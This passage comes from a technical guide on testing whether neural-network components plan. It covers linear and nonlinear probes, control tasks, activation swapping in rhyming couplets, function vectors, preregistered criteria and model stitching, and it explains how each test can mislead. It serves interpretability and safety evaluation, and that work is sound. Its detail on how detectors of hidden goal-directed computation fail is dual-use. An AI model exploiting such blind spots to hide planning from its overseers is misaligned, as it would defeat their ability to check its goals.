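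All the models did well on nouns that take "a", but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". The share of correct "an" answers rose at 4 billion parameters, rose again at 8 billion, and passed 80 percent at 14 billion. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an".

To check that these features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In cases the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. To test whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, they froze all other features. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features.

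In a second task, models read a sentence in which some animals leave, then had to write "there is 1" or "there are" with a larger number. Small models chose the wrong verb but still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result early enough to choose the verb. Models performed worse with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and changing the features had little effect. The ability therefore seems to consist of separate mechanisms for common cases rather than a general capacity to handle new goals.

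Rhyming couplets gave a mixed result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases. That satisfies the forward condition. The words leading up to the new rhyme also changed, but with its features still boosted, a model was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets, though they found traces of it over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night".

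As models grew, forward planning improved before backward planning did. The largest model in these causal tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how far ahead much larger systems plan.

### Why the definition decides the verdict

Whether the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model plans depends on the definition used. It meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions when producing "an accountant", but when writing couplets it meets the forward condition and shows little sign of the backward one. Neither experiment establishes that the model forms several candidates and evaluates their consequences, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires.

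A probe can read information from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3 8B. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases. A tester who required only readable information would have reported planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, likewise define a weaker notion of planning based on probes and a stricter one based on causes, and find models that meet only the weaker one.

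The right definition of planning depends on how the verdict will be used. If engineers want to know whether a predictor's outputs depend at all on anticipated future actions, look-ahead is enough to justify a closer examination. If they must decide whether the component could pursue a goal in untested circumstances, they need evidence that it compares alternatives and succeeds in new situations.

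### Writing the claim down before the test

Analysts who choose a definition after seeing the results can usually find one that the component meets, or one that it fails. Technical settings give them similar freedom. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these settings matter in circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour. Circuit discovery is also the first step of Nainani and colleagues' procedure. The behaviour Mahale studied was the ability of GPT-2, a small language model, to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

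Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of circuit-discovery settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a statement about which layers were responsible for the behaviour and how many parts were involved. Statements from two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common located it in late layers. When Mahale fixed the most influential setting, the measure of performance, the disagreement rate was still 59 percent. The study covers one model and one task and does not concern planning, but a tester who bases a verdict on a discovered circuit should check that the verdict holds under other reasonable settings.

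Psychologists adopted preregistration, recording hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, after flexible methods had produced many false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) urges researchers who study neural networks to build comparable safeguards. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a strict version in which the researchers archive the thresholds, test cases, random seeds and statistics before each measurement, along with the exact wording of the conclusion each outcome would support. They never lower a threshold afterwards, and they archive any amendment before collecting the data it applies to.

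It also helps to divide "planning" into separate claims, each of which could be false without the others being false. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does this for the Sokoban finding. Two of its claims are that the agent's representations predict several future steps, not only the next action, and that the agent revises a plan when the current route is blocked or a better one exists.

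For the maze network, a tester might write the following rule. After the tester replaces the planner's messages with random ones, the network counts as computing the turn if a probe on it still predicts the turn in at least 80 of 100 unseen mazes and a similar probe trained on the screen succeeds in at most 60. If the network's probe succeeds in fewer than 65, the tester reports that this probe found no evidence. Any other result is undecided. The numbers are illustrative, but a tester needs a rule for undecided cases, as the 36 unclassified Python exercises show.

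Setting a threshold usually takes some trial runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends disclosing them, including how many variants the researchers tried, because AI experiments are easy to repeat until one succeeds. Trial runs can also reveal a faulty threshold. In one of Sion's experiments, a probe had to choose between two candidates in each of two related problems, and the correct answer switched from one problem to the other. Independent guesses would both be right with probability ½ · ½ = 0.25, which was the original threshold. But a probe that always gives different answers to the two problems gets both right half the time, even if it doesn't know which answer belongs to which problem. Simulations revealed the error, and Sion changed the measure before collecting the data.

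Sion's main experiment shows the value of a written criterion when the result is disappointing. A probe had to identify an intermediate step on the path that a language model did not choose, in both members of a pair of problems. Sion fixed this criterion in advance and opened the sealed test data only once. The probe succeeded on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5 percent. Sion reported that the criterion had not been met. Later checks found that the probe's method of representing the candidates could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The failure is therefore evidence against that probe, but it does not establish whether the model represented the path.

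## Reading plans out of a component with probes

Probing for a future action is usually the first test to run because it needs only recorded activations and a small classifier. But a probe can score well on a component that does not plan and badly on one that does, so most of the effort goes into explaining the score.

### The procedure

A tester who wants to know whether the next turn is readable from the maze network can proceed in five steps:

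1. Choose the label, for example the direction the player takes at the next junction, three steps before reaching it. Leave out forced turns, and include plenty of mazes in which the obvious cue is wrong, such as an exit on the right whose route starts to the left.
2. Run the network on many mazes and save every layer's activations at that step.
3. Split the data so that no maze appears in both the training half and the test half.
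4. Fit a linear probe to the training half.
5. Score the probe on the test half and compare the result with four baselines.

The split matters because successive screens from one maze look alike, so a probe trained on one of them could predict the turn for the others by memorising the maze. Mirrored or rotated copies cause the same problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, also had this problem with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because activations from one piece of reasoning are strongly correlated. They divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

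A linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* contains one row of weights for each label, and *b* contains one constant for each label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "left" scores 2.0 and "right" scores 0.5, the probability of "left" is e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>0.5</sup>) ≈ 0.82. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable and leaves the component unchanged.

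Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data from LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17 percent of the activations belonged to the target class, so a probe that always predicted the other class would have been 83 percent accurate. They instead reported the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a random member of the target class a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

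The table shows the baselines, with invented scores for a maze probe that is right 86 percent of the time.

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What a high score would mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Fit the same kind of probe to everything the component receives, including messages from the planner | The turn was readable before the component did anything | 58% |
| Untrained network | Fit the probe to a copy of the component with random parameters | The architecture exposes the turn without any learning | 61% |
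| Control task | Fit the probe to the same activations with arbitrary labels | The probe can memorize its way to a good score | 55% |
| Position | Fit a probe that sees only the number of steps played so far | The turn follows from how far the game has gone | 54% |

The maze probe beats the best baseline by 25 points. With 200 test mazes, the sampling error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the planner had sent its chosen route to the network, the raw-input baseline would have scored close to 100 percent, and the probe's 86 percent would have been uninformative.

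Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), also recommends an upper bound, such as the score of a separate network trained to predict the label directly from the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), advises repeating the test with other random seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as the best result.

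### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task to measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorization. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and remembering its tag.

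*Selectivity* is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. For ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the large one could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorizing. Cutting it to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help. The large probe also made characteristic mistakes, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect it was combining two separate cues, one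 for names and one for a final *s*.

A control task for planning works only if the labelled items recur. If the tester gives each maze its own random turn, the control probe will score near chance on the test half, however large the probe is, because no maze appears in both halves of the data. The tester should instead assign the random turns to something that recurs across mazes, such as the pattern of walls around the junction. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extended them part of the way. When a property depended on two or three successive tokens, they assigned the arbitrary labels to pairs or triples of tokens. They also kept each label as frequent as in the real task,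 so that guessing common labels would score the same on both tasks.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected to this measure in *Probing via Prompting*. If a control task measured only the probe's ability to memorize, its score would not depend on which network the probe was reading. They ran one control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters. A linear probe scored 48.75 percent on the trained model and 35.76 percent on the random one, and a small neural network scored 69.58 and 45.71 percent. The control score therefore also reflects how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but more selective, at 31.4. They suggest that words are harder to identify in the second layer.

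A component that preserves its input faithfully makes memorizing easy, so it may show low selectivity even if it also contains a plan. Selectivity can also rank methods in the wrong order. Li and colleagues developed an alternative to probes that trains a short prefix to make GPT-2 answer the question itself. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared. But on the random network it identified parts of speech only 13.14 percent of the time, compared with 12.58 percent for always guessing the most common tag, so the prefix had learned almost nothing by itself.

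A tester can run both the real task and the control task on a trained model and a random one, and report all four scores. In Li and colleagues' data, the linear probe on the trained model scored 89.56 percent on the real task and 48.75 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 40.81. On the random model it scored 38.84 and 35.76 percent, a selectivity of 3.08. Training made parts of speech far more readable, and this gain was much larger than the gain in identifying words. A tester should compare two layers or components on selectivity alone only if their control scores are similar.

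### What a good score establishes

A maze probe that beats all four baselines establishes only the first of the five claims, that the turn is readable. Even if the probe does much better than the raw-input baseline, this does not show that the network computed the turn, because merely rearranging the input can make the turn easier to read. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that can then be checked with causal tests.

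The probe itself provides one such check, called *amnesic probing*. If *w* is the direction in which a two-label probe reads the turn, the tester can remove that direction from the activations:

*h̃* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖<sup>2</sup>) *w*.

For *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). If the system then makes worse moves, it probably used the information the probe detected, unless the removal also damaged something else. If nothing changes, the information may still matter, since the network could have a second copy. Belinkov's review reports mixed results from such interventions. One group improved a language model's grammar by using a probe to adjust its activations, while another found that a property with a high probe score could often be removed with little loss of performance.

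### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui compared probing with a causal test in 14 language models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families. Each model read the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and wrote the second. They asked whether the activations at the line break already contain information about the word that will end the second line.

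Ma and Rui generated 1,200 couplets with another language model, removed the second lines, and had each model they studied write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the final word of the model's line from its activations, using separate probes for the last word of the first line, the line break, and several positions in the second line. They trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on the other 200.

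The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency. In couplets they did far better, so the information is specific to text that requires it. Ma and Rui measured how concentrated this information was at the line break by comparing the probe there with the probe at the next position, using the layer where the first probe had its largest lead. In Gemma-3 this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models. Choosing the best layer inflates small gaps somewhat, so 0.11 deserves less weight than 0.38.

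These scores could arise without look-ahead. The rhyme word comes just before the line break, and attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a language model, may have copied it to the break. The probe could then have learned that "night" often follows "fright". Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves.

They therefore replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a run whose first line ended in a different rhyme. ("Swapping activations to see whether a plan is used" explains the method.) In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme at a rate of up to 0.63. In the other 13 models, the rate stayed near zero at every layer. The probe and swap results differed most sharply in Gemma-3-12B, which had a clearly positive probe gap but never switched rhymes.

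Ma and Rui report a gap clearly above zero for six models: the four Gemma-3 models and the largest model in each of the other two families. A tester who took that gap as proof that a model uses the line break would have been right about only one of the six. This shows that probe results can mislead, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do, because the models are related and all did the same task.

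The result also concerns only one site, the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word in all layers at once, Qwen3-32B switched rhymes in 76 percent of completions and Llama-3.1-70B in 75 percent. These models do use information about the rhyme, but they continue to take it from the original word, and the copy at the line break makes little difference.

Even the positive case is modest evidence of planning. The rate of 0.63 rests on five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, has a 95 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.78, and ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 between pairs. A larger experiment, which added an average difference between two rhymes to the activations, confirmed the effect with rates of 0.85 to 0.95. Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. Patching only what these heads took from the rhyme word gave a rate of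 0.57, about 90 percent of the full effect. Patching the feed-forward layers, which process information at one position, had no effect. These results are compatible with a model that copies the sound "-ight" to the line break and chooses the word much later.

### Readable without being needed

A small preregistered study from 2026, which its author published as a forum post, found that training does not always leave out information the task doesn't require. This weakens the argument that finding one of the player's distant turns in a pure predictor's activations is suspicious in itself because the predictor has no use for it.

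The author trained small transformers on seven kinds of sequence, including Othello games, music by Bach and aircraft tracks. The author hypothesized that a network encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires that feature. For two of the seven domains, the author posted numerical predictions to a public repository before training the networks.

One domain was paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current square and the destination, but not on the starting square, so the author predicted that a probe for the starting square would beat the untrained baseline by no more than 0.10. The probe scored 0.20 and the baseline 0.05, a lead of 0.15. The other domain was a web server's log, where the supposedly useless feature was a running count of large responses. The probe's lead there was 0.29. Because the count rises during a session, a probe could estimate it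 from position, but the lead was still 0.22 after the strictest correction for position.

The author explains the maze result by arguing that attention carries early inputs forward whether or not they are useful. That does not explain the running count, which the network has to add up. Some useless features were absent, as the hypothesis predicted. For example, the networks trained on Bach contained almost no information about the beat within the bar, with a lead of 0.006.

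This is one person's project with toy networks and largely AI-written code. For the two preregistered domains, it had no direct check of how often the networks predicted a valid next step. It cannot provide an error rate, but its result agrees with an experiment described in Belinkov's review. Researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from those models.

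That experiment suggests a further control for the maze network. The tester can train a second copy on recordings of a player who moves at random, then probe it for the turn an expert would take. If the probe is as accurate on the second copy as on the original, the original's score reflects a general encoding of the maze and is weak evidence that the network anticipates the player.

### How a probe can miss a plan

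A low probe score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe could not extract it, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that it is absent.

The tester may have chosen the wrong label. As Belinkov points out, a probe can find only the property it was trained to find, and a network may not represent a route in the tester's terms. The maze network might represent the next few squares on the route but not left or right turns. For this reason, the probes in "A full test of one agent that plans in Sokoban" label squares of the board. A label can also be too precise. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal. As the grids grew, their probe identified the goal's exact square less often, but the squares it marked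 as the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true one in all but the largest grids. Counting only exact matches would have made it seem that the model had lost track of its goal.

The information may also be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Suppose one activation is 1 when the exit is on the left, another is 1 when the screen is mirrored, and the player must turn left when exactly one of them is 1. The two activations determine the turn, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right.

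Arghal and colleagues report a large difference between linear and nonlinear probes. To reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, they gave a probe the activations and the coordinates of one square, and had it predict what the square contained. A linear probe was right 39.1 percent of the time and a small neural network about 70 percent. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the comparison was unfair to the linear probe. The linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to a separate one from the coordinates, so it ranks the squares from most to least likely to contain the goal in the same order whatever the activations are. A separate linear probe for every square would have been a better test.

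A linear probe also assumes that the information lies in the same direction for every input. An experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas shows how this assumption can fail. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to distinguish the activations that produced the right answer from those that did not. Over 25 tasks, its average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On one task about causal judgements, the probe for Qwen scored 0.52, close to chance. When they built a separate direction for each question from the same activations and turned the model's state towards it, accuracy on that task rose from 56 to 86 percent.

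Part of that gain is unsurprising, because they used the correct answers to sort the activations. But the directions differed between questions. When they averaged the directions over each task, the average accuracy across the 25 tasks was no better than without intervention. If the maze network encoded its routes in a different direction for each maze, a single probe might miss them all.

### Vectors that steer but cannot be read

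Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases in which a change to the activations makes a model perform a task although the answer is not readable from them. Nadaf averaged a model's activations over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capital cities, and subtracted the average over prompts without examples. The difference is a *function vector*, *v*. Adding it to the activations *h* of a new prompt without examples,

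*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

often makes the model do the task, with α setting the strength.

Nadaf's main readout was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers and so needs no training. The answer counted as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10 percent of the time. The study covered 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. In ten of them, the vector steered the model but the answer was not readable with the logit lens at any layer. The reverse occurred in three. When the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named capitals, steering was 88 percent accurate, while the logit lens found the answer in only 5.6 percent of cases.

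A trained neural-network probe then recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. It failed in the other five, but most of these failures are weak evidence that the answer is unreadable. Three concern the colours of objects. So few colours occur that a control probe with shuffled labels had the right one among its top ten guesses 88 to 99 percent of the time, so a real probe could hardly do better. A fourth concerns synonyms, where the probe had only 88 word pairs for training and testing together. The strongest evidence of an unreadable answer comes from the fifth, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to give the first letter of a word.

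The readings also came from runs without the vector, so the answer may have been unreadable because the model had not yet worked it out. Nadaf likewise interprets the vectors as instructions to carry out a computation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the base Llama model the logit lens found almost nothing for capitals or first letters even after Nadaf had added the vector. Still, if a component plans only in response to a cue that is missing from all the test inputs, a better probe would not help, because the component's activations on those inputs contain no plan to read.

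### When to use a nonlinear probe

A small neural network is worth trying as a probe when a linear probe fails and the tester has some reason to expect the component to combine several facts, as in the example of the mirrored screen. On the first-letter task in Nadaf's study, the logit lens found the letter in 8.1 percent of cases for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network had the letter among its top ten guesses in 91.2 percent of cases, compared with 34.6 percent for the control.

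Success with a nonlinear probe is harder to interpret. In the mirrored maze, such a probe would predict the turn perfectly, but it might be combining the two facts itself when the network never does. Barez and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random parameters appear to implement a chosen algorithm. Hewitt and Liang found the same trade-off on a smaller scale when they probed ELMo for which word each word depends on grammatically. Replacing their simplest probe with a neural network raised accuracy from 89.0 to 92.3 percent but lowered selectivity from 6.6 to −0.7. The tester should therefore begin with about ten hidden units, add more only if accuracy improves without a loss of selectivity, and use the same kind of probe on the baselines.

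Arghal and colleagues' attempt to read whole plans shows why those baselines matter. They trained a four-layer transformer as a probe to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves from its activations. To keep the probe from doing its own planning, they made it predict all ten moves at once, so it could not base later moves on its earlier predictions. Using activations recorded before the model had reasoned about the map, the probe got the first move right 40.31 percent of the time and all of the first four moves right 13 percent of the time. Using activations recorded after the reasoning, the figures were 53.92 and 9 percent.

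The only baseline was random guessing, which would get all four moves right about 0.4 percent of the time and is too easy to beat. If each move were right 40 percent of the time independently of the others, all four would be right in only 2.6 percent of cases, so the moves must be strongly related, perhaps because routes often continue in a straight line. A baseline that repeated a single direction would do better than chance. The activations also contain a rough map with the positions of the player and the goal, so the decoder, a four-layer transformer, might compute part of the route from that map. Training the same decoder on the text of the map would show how much of the plan it can compute without the activations.

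## Stitching a component into another network

In stitching, the tester reads the component's activations with part of an existing network and trains only a thin layer to connect the two. This looks like a stricter test than training a new probe, which may do some of the computation itself. But experiments on image classifiers show that even if the early layers of the maze network can feed the last layers of a network that chooses moves, it does not follow that the maze network did the hard part of the computation.

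### The method

The network that supplies the early layers is the *sender*, and the one that supplies the late layers is the *receiver*. The tester proceeds in five steps:

1. Cut both networks, keeping the sender's layers before its cut and the receiver's layers after its own.
2. Freeze both parts, so that training cannot change them.
3. Insert the stitch between them, usually a single linear layer.
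4. Train only the stitch, on examples of some task.
5. Score the combination on unseen examples and compare the result with the receiver's own score before anyone cut it.

For a sender *A* and a receiver *B*, the stitched model is

*F*(*x*) = *B*<sub>late</sub>(*s*(*A*<sub>early</sub>(*x*))), with *s*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*.

Training adjusts only the matrix *W* and the constants *b*. If both networks produce 512 numbers at the cut, the stitch still has 512 · 512 + 512 = 262,656 parameters. Stitches for image networks are usually smaller, because they apply the same weighted sums at every position in the picture. Such a stitch cannot carry information between positions, which helps with mazes, where the tester doesn't want the stitch to relate the player's position to the exit.

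*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the stitching layer to test whether one image classifier could use another's internal representation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) turned it into a general method for comparing networks. It measures the *stitching penalty*, which is the error of the stitched model minus the error of the receiver alone. If the receiver is wrong 7 percent of the time and the stitched model is wrong 9 percent of the time, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

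The penalties for swapping early layers were small, at most 3 points between networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and at most 5 between networks trained with and without labels. Early layers trained on more data even improved a weaker receiver. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. To check that the stitch alone did not explain the small penalties, they also tried an untrained sender, and the penalty was high, especially at late cuts.

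By the same reasoning, a maze network that stitches well into a planner would contain much the same information as the planner at that depth.

### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this reasoning on networks whose information they controlled. They put handwritten digits on backgrounds in ten colours. One network learned to name the digit while the colours varied at random, and another learned to name the colour while the digits varied. They then trained stitches on images in which digit and colour always agreed. Stitching the colour network into the digit network worked at every cut, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

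The colour network might have passed on the shapes of the digits without using them itself. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits. They then trained and tested the stitch only on colour patches, which contained no digits. On its own, the receiver recognised 99 percent of grey digits. The stitched model, which used the receiver's late layers, classified 100 percent of the colour patches correctly at every cut.

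They then replaced the sender with random data. For each class, they generated one random list of numbers and added noise to make a cluster of variants. They fed these clusters through a stitch into a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives this result and three others as percentages correct, with the cuts running from earliest to latest.

| Sender → receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | Receiver alone |
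|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → photographs | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Photographs → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Photographs → stylized pictures | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized pictures → photographs | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

In the birdsong case, the receiver had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from images of their songs' sound spectra. The stitch connected it to a photograph classifier and was trained on photographs in ten categories. At the last cut, the combination classified 88.4 percent of the photographs correctly, while the birdsong network identified 78.0 percent of its birds. These scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that the photograph network's representation is better. Smith and colleagues chose the birdsong score as a demanding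 baseline, because the birdsong network alone gets only 6.6 percent of the photographs right. The stylized pictures are ImageNet photographs with misleading textures, which force a network to rely on shape.

In a further experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined it with a stitch trained to make the network label each digit as the next one, so that a 0 was labeled 1. With the cut at an early layer, accuracy on the shifted labels was lower than the original network's 99 percent, but at later layers it matched. Even a perfect stitch between two halves of one network therefore does not show that a class means the same thing on both sides. A stitch in a maze-solving network could likewise turn every "left" into "right".

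### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues explain these results by how well the sender's activations separate the classes. Suppose the activations form one tight cluster per class, with centres *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, and let *t*<sub>*i*</sub> be some activations that make the receiver output label *i*. The stitch then has to satisfy

*Wc*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b* = *t*<sub>*i*</sub> for every class *i*.

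A linear stitch that can mix all the activations can map the cluster centres to any targets, provided that no centre lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Four random centres in a space of 512 dimensions practically always meet this condition. For example, if the centres are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their targets are (3, 1) and (−2, 4), a matrix *W* with rows (3, −2) and (1, 4) maps each centre to its target, with *b* = 0. If an activation differs from its centre by a vector *e*, its image differs from the target by *We*, so tight clusters stay tight unless the stitch magnifies these differences. This calculation does not depend on why the sender separated the classes.

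When Smith and colleagues doubled the radius of the noise around each centre, accuracy with a digit classifier as the receiver fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent. The drop supports their explanation, but the test was mild, since accuracy was nearly perfect even with the widest clusters.

Their results with untrained senders are more troubling for a tester. Plain colours stay separate even after passing through layers with random parameters, where a linear probe could identify them 100 percent of the time. An untrained sender stitched into the grey-digit classifier therefore reached 100 percent accuracy on the colour patches. An untrained sender is a useful control only if the task is hard enough that it fails. Colour patches are too easy, but ImageNet-style photographs might be hard enough.

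Smith and colleagues describe the stitch and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe". The tester needs the same baselines as for any other probe, such as the raw input.

### Choosing among four moves

Choosing a move in a maze is a four-way classification task (up, down, left or right). If the maze network's activations fall into four clusters according to the correct move, a stitch can connect them to almost any receiver that outputs moves. A search inside the maze network would produce such clusters, but so would memorized moves or a message from the planner.

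The stitched network can also score well without any such clusters. If the sender passes on a clear map with the exit marked, and the receiver contains most of a planner, the receiver can find the route itself. Cutting the receiver later leaves it less able to do this. But after a late cut, the receiver does little except turn clusters into outputs, so almost any sender that separates the moves will succeed.

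Cutting the two networks at different depths makes the result still harder to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of one to every block of the other. A late layer of the sender worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver, with depth measured as a proportion of each network's length, although they had expected each layer to match only its near neighbours. They suggest that late layers may retain mainly the class, which the stitch only has to pass on, or that the stitch may find unnatural activations that happen to produce the right output. Their numerical check could not settle which explanation is correct.

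A high planning score after stitching does not show that the stitched component plans. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for five simulated environments, including mazes and an object-pushing task. Each predictor received its images through a different frozen vision network. They then joined layers from two predictors with small trained adapters and measured how often a separate planner succeeded when it used the combined predictor. Several pairs of good predictors kept most of their planning performance. This is the closest published use of stitching to the problem of leaks, but the planner was outside the stitched component. The result shows that the predictions remained useful to a planner, which is expected of good predictions, and is not evidence that the predictors planned.

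### When a stitch fails

A low score could mean that the sender lacks the information or that the stitch trained badly. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision networks trained on different data for different purposes, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both have 24 layers. The researchers fed the output of layer 2 of DINOv2 into SigLIP2 and trained the stitch from random values to classify satellite images, which gave an accuracy of 25.1 percent. Accuracy rose to 51.7 percent when they trained the same stitch to reproduce SigLIP2's final activations before training it to classify.

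Neither network had changed, so the first result was a false negative about their compatibility. Mai and colleagues attribute it to the early cut, which leaves a long chain of frozen layers between the training signal and the stitch. However, their stitch was a small neural network, and a linear stitch reached only 26.1 percent at this cut even with the improved training. A more powerful stitch can thus succeed where a simpler one fails, but it also gives a tester more reason to suspect that the stitch, rather than the networks it joins, produces the result.

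The result also depends on the stitch's random starting values. In one experiment with noise clusters, Smith and colleagues changed only these values and obtained accuracies between 40 and 80 percent from the same receiver, so a tester who trained only one stitch could have reported either a low or a high accuracy.

Stitching can also fail because the sender is weak. In the table above, the network trained on stylized pictures never stitched well into the photograph classifier, and Smith and colleagues point out that it was poor at its own task. Mai and colleagues found the same with CLIP, the weakest network in their comparison. It did not work as a sender to a stronger receiver, but it performed well as a receiver with a stronger sender. A maze network that predicts badly might also stitch badly, whether or not it plans.

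Comparing a stitched network with the unstitched originals can also mislead, because the stitch adds trainable parameters. When Smith and colleagues stitched the digit classifier to itself, its accuracy on images with matching colours rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent. Mai and colleagues therefore compare each combination with *self-stitches*, in which the same kind of stitch joins the two halves of a single network. At layer 22, the self-stitches scored 69.9 percent for DINOv2 and 68.9 percent for SigLIP2, while the two mixed combinations scored 71.8 and 72.2 percent. This advantage of 2 or 3 points is much smaller than a comparison with the unstitched networks would suggest.

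### Matching the receiver's activations

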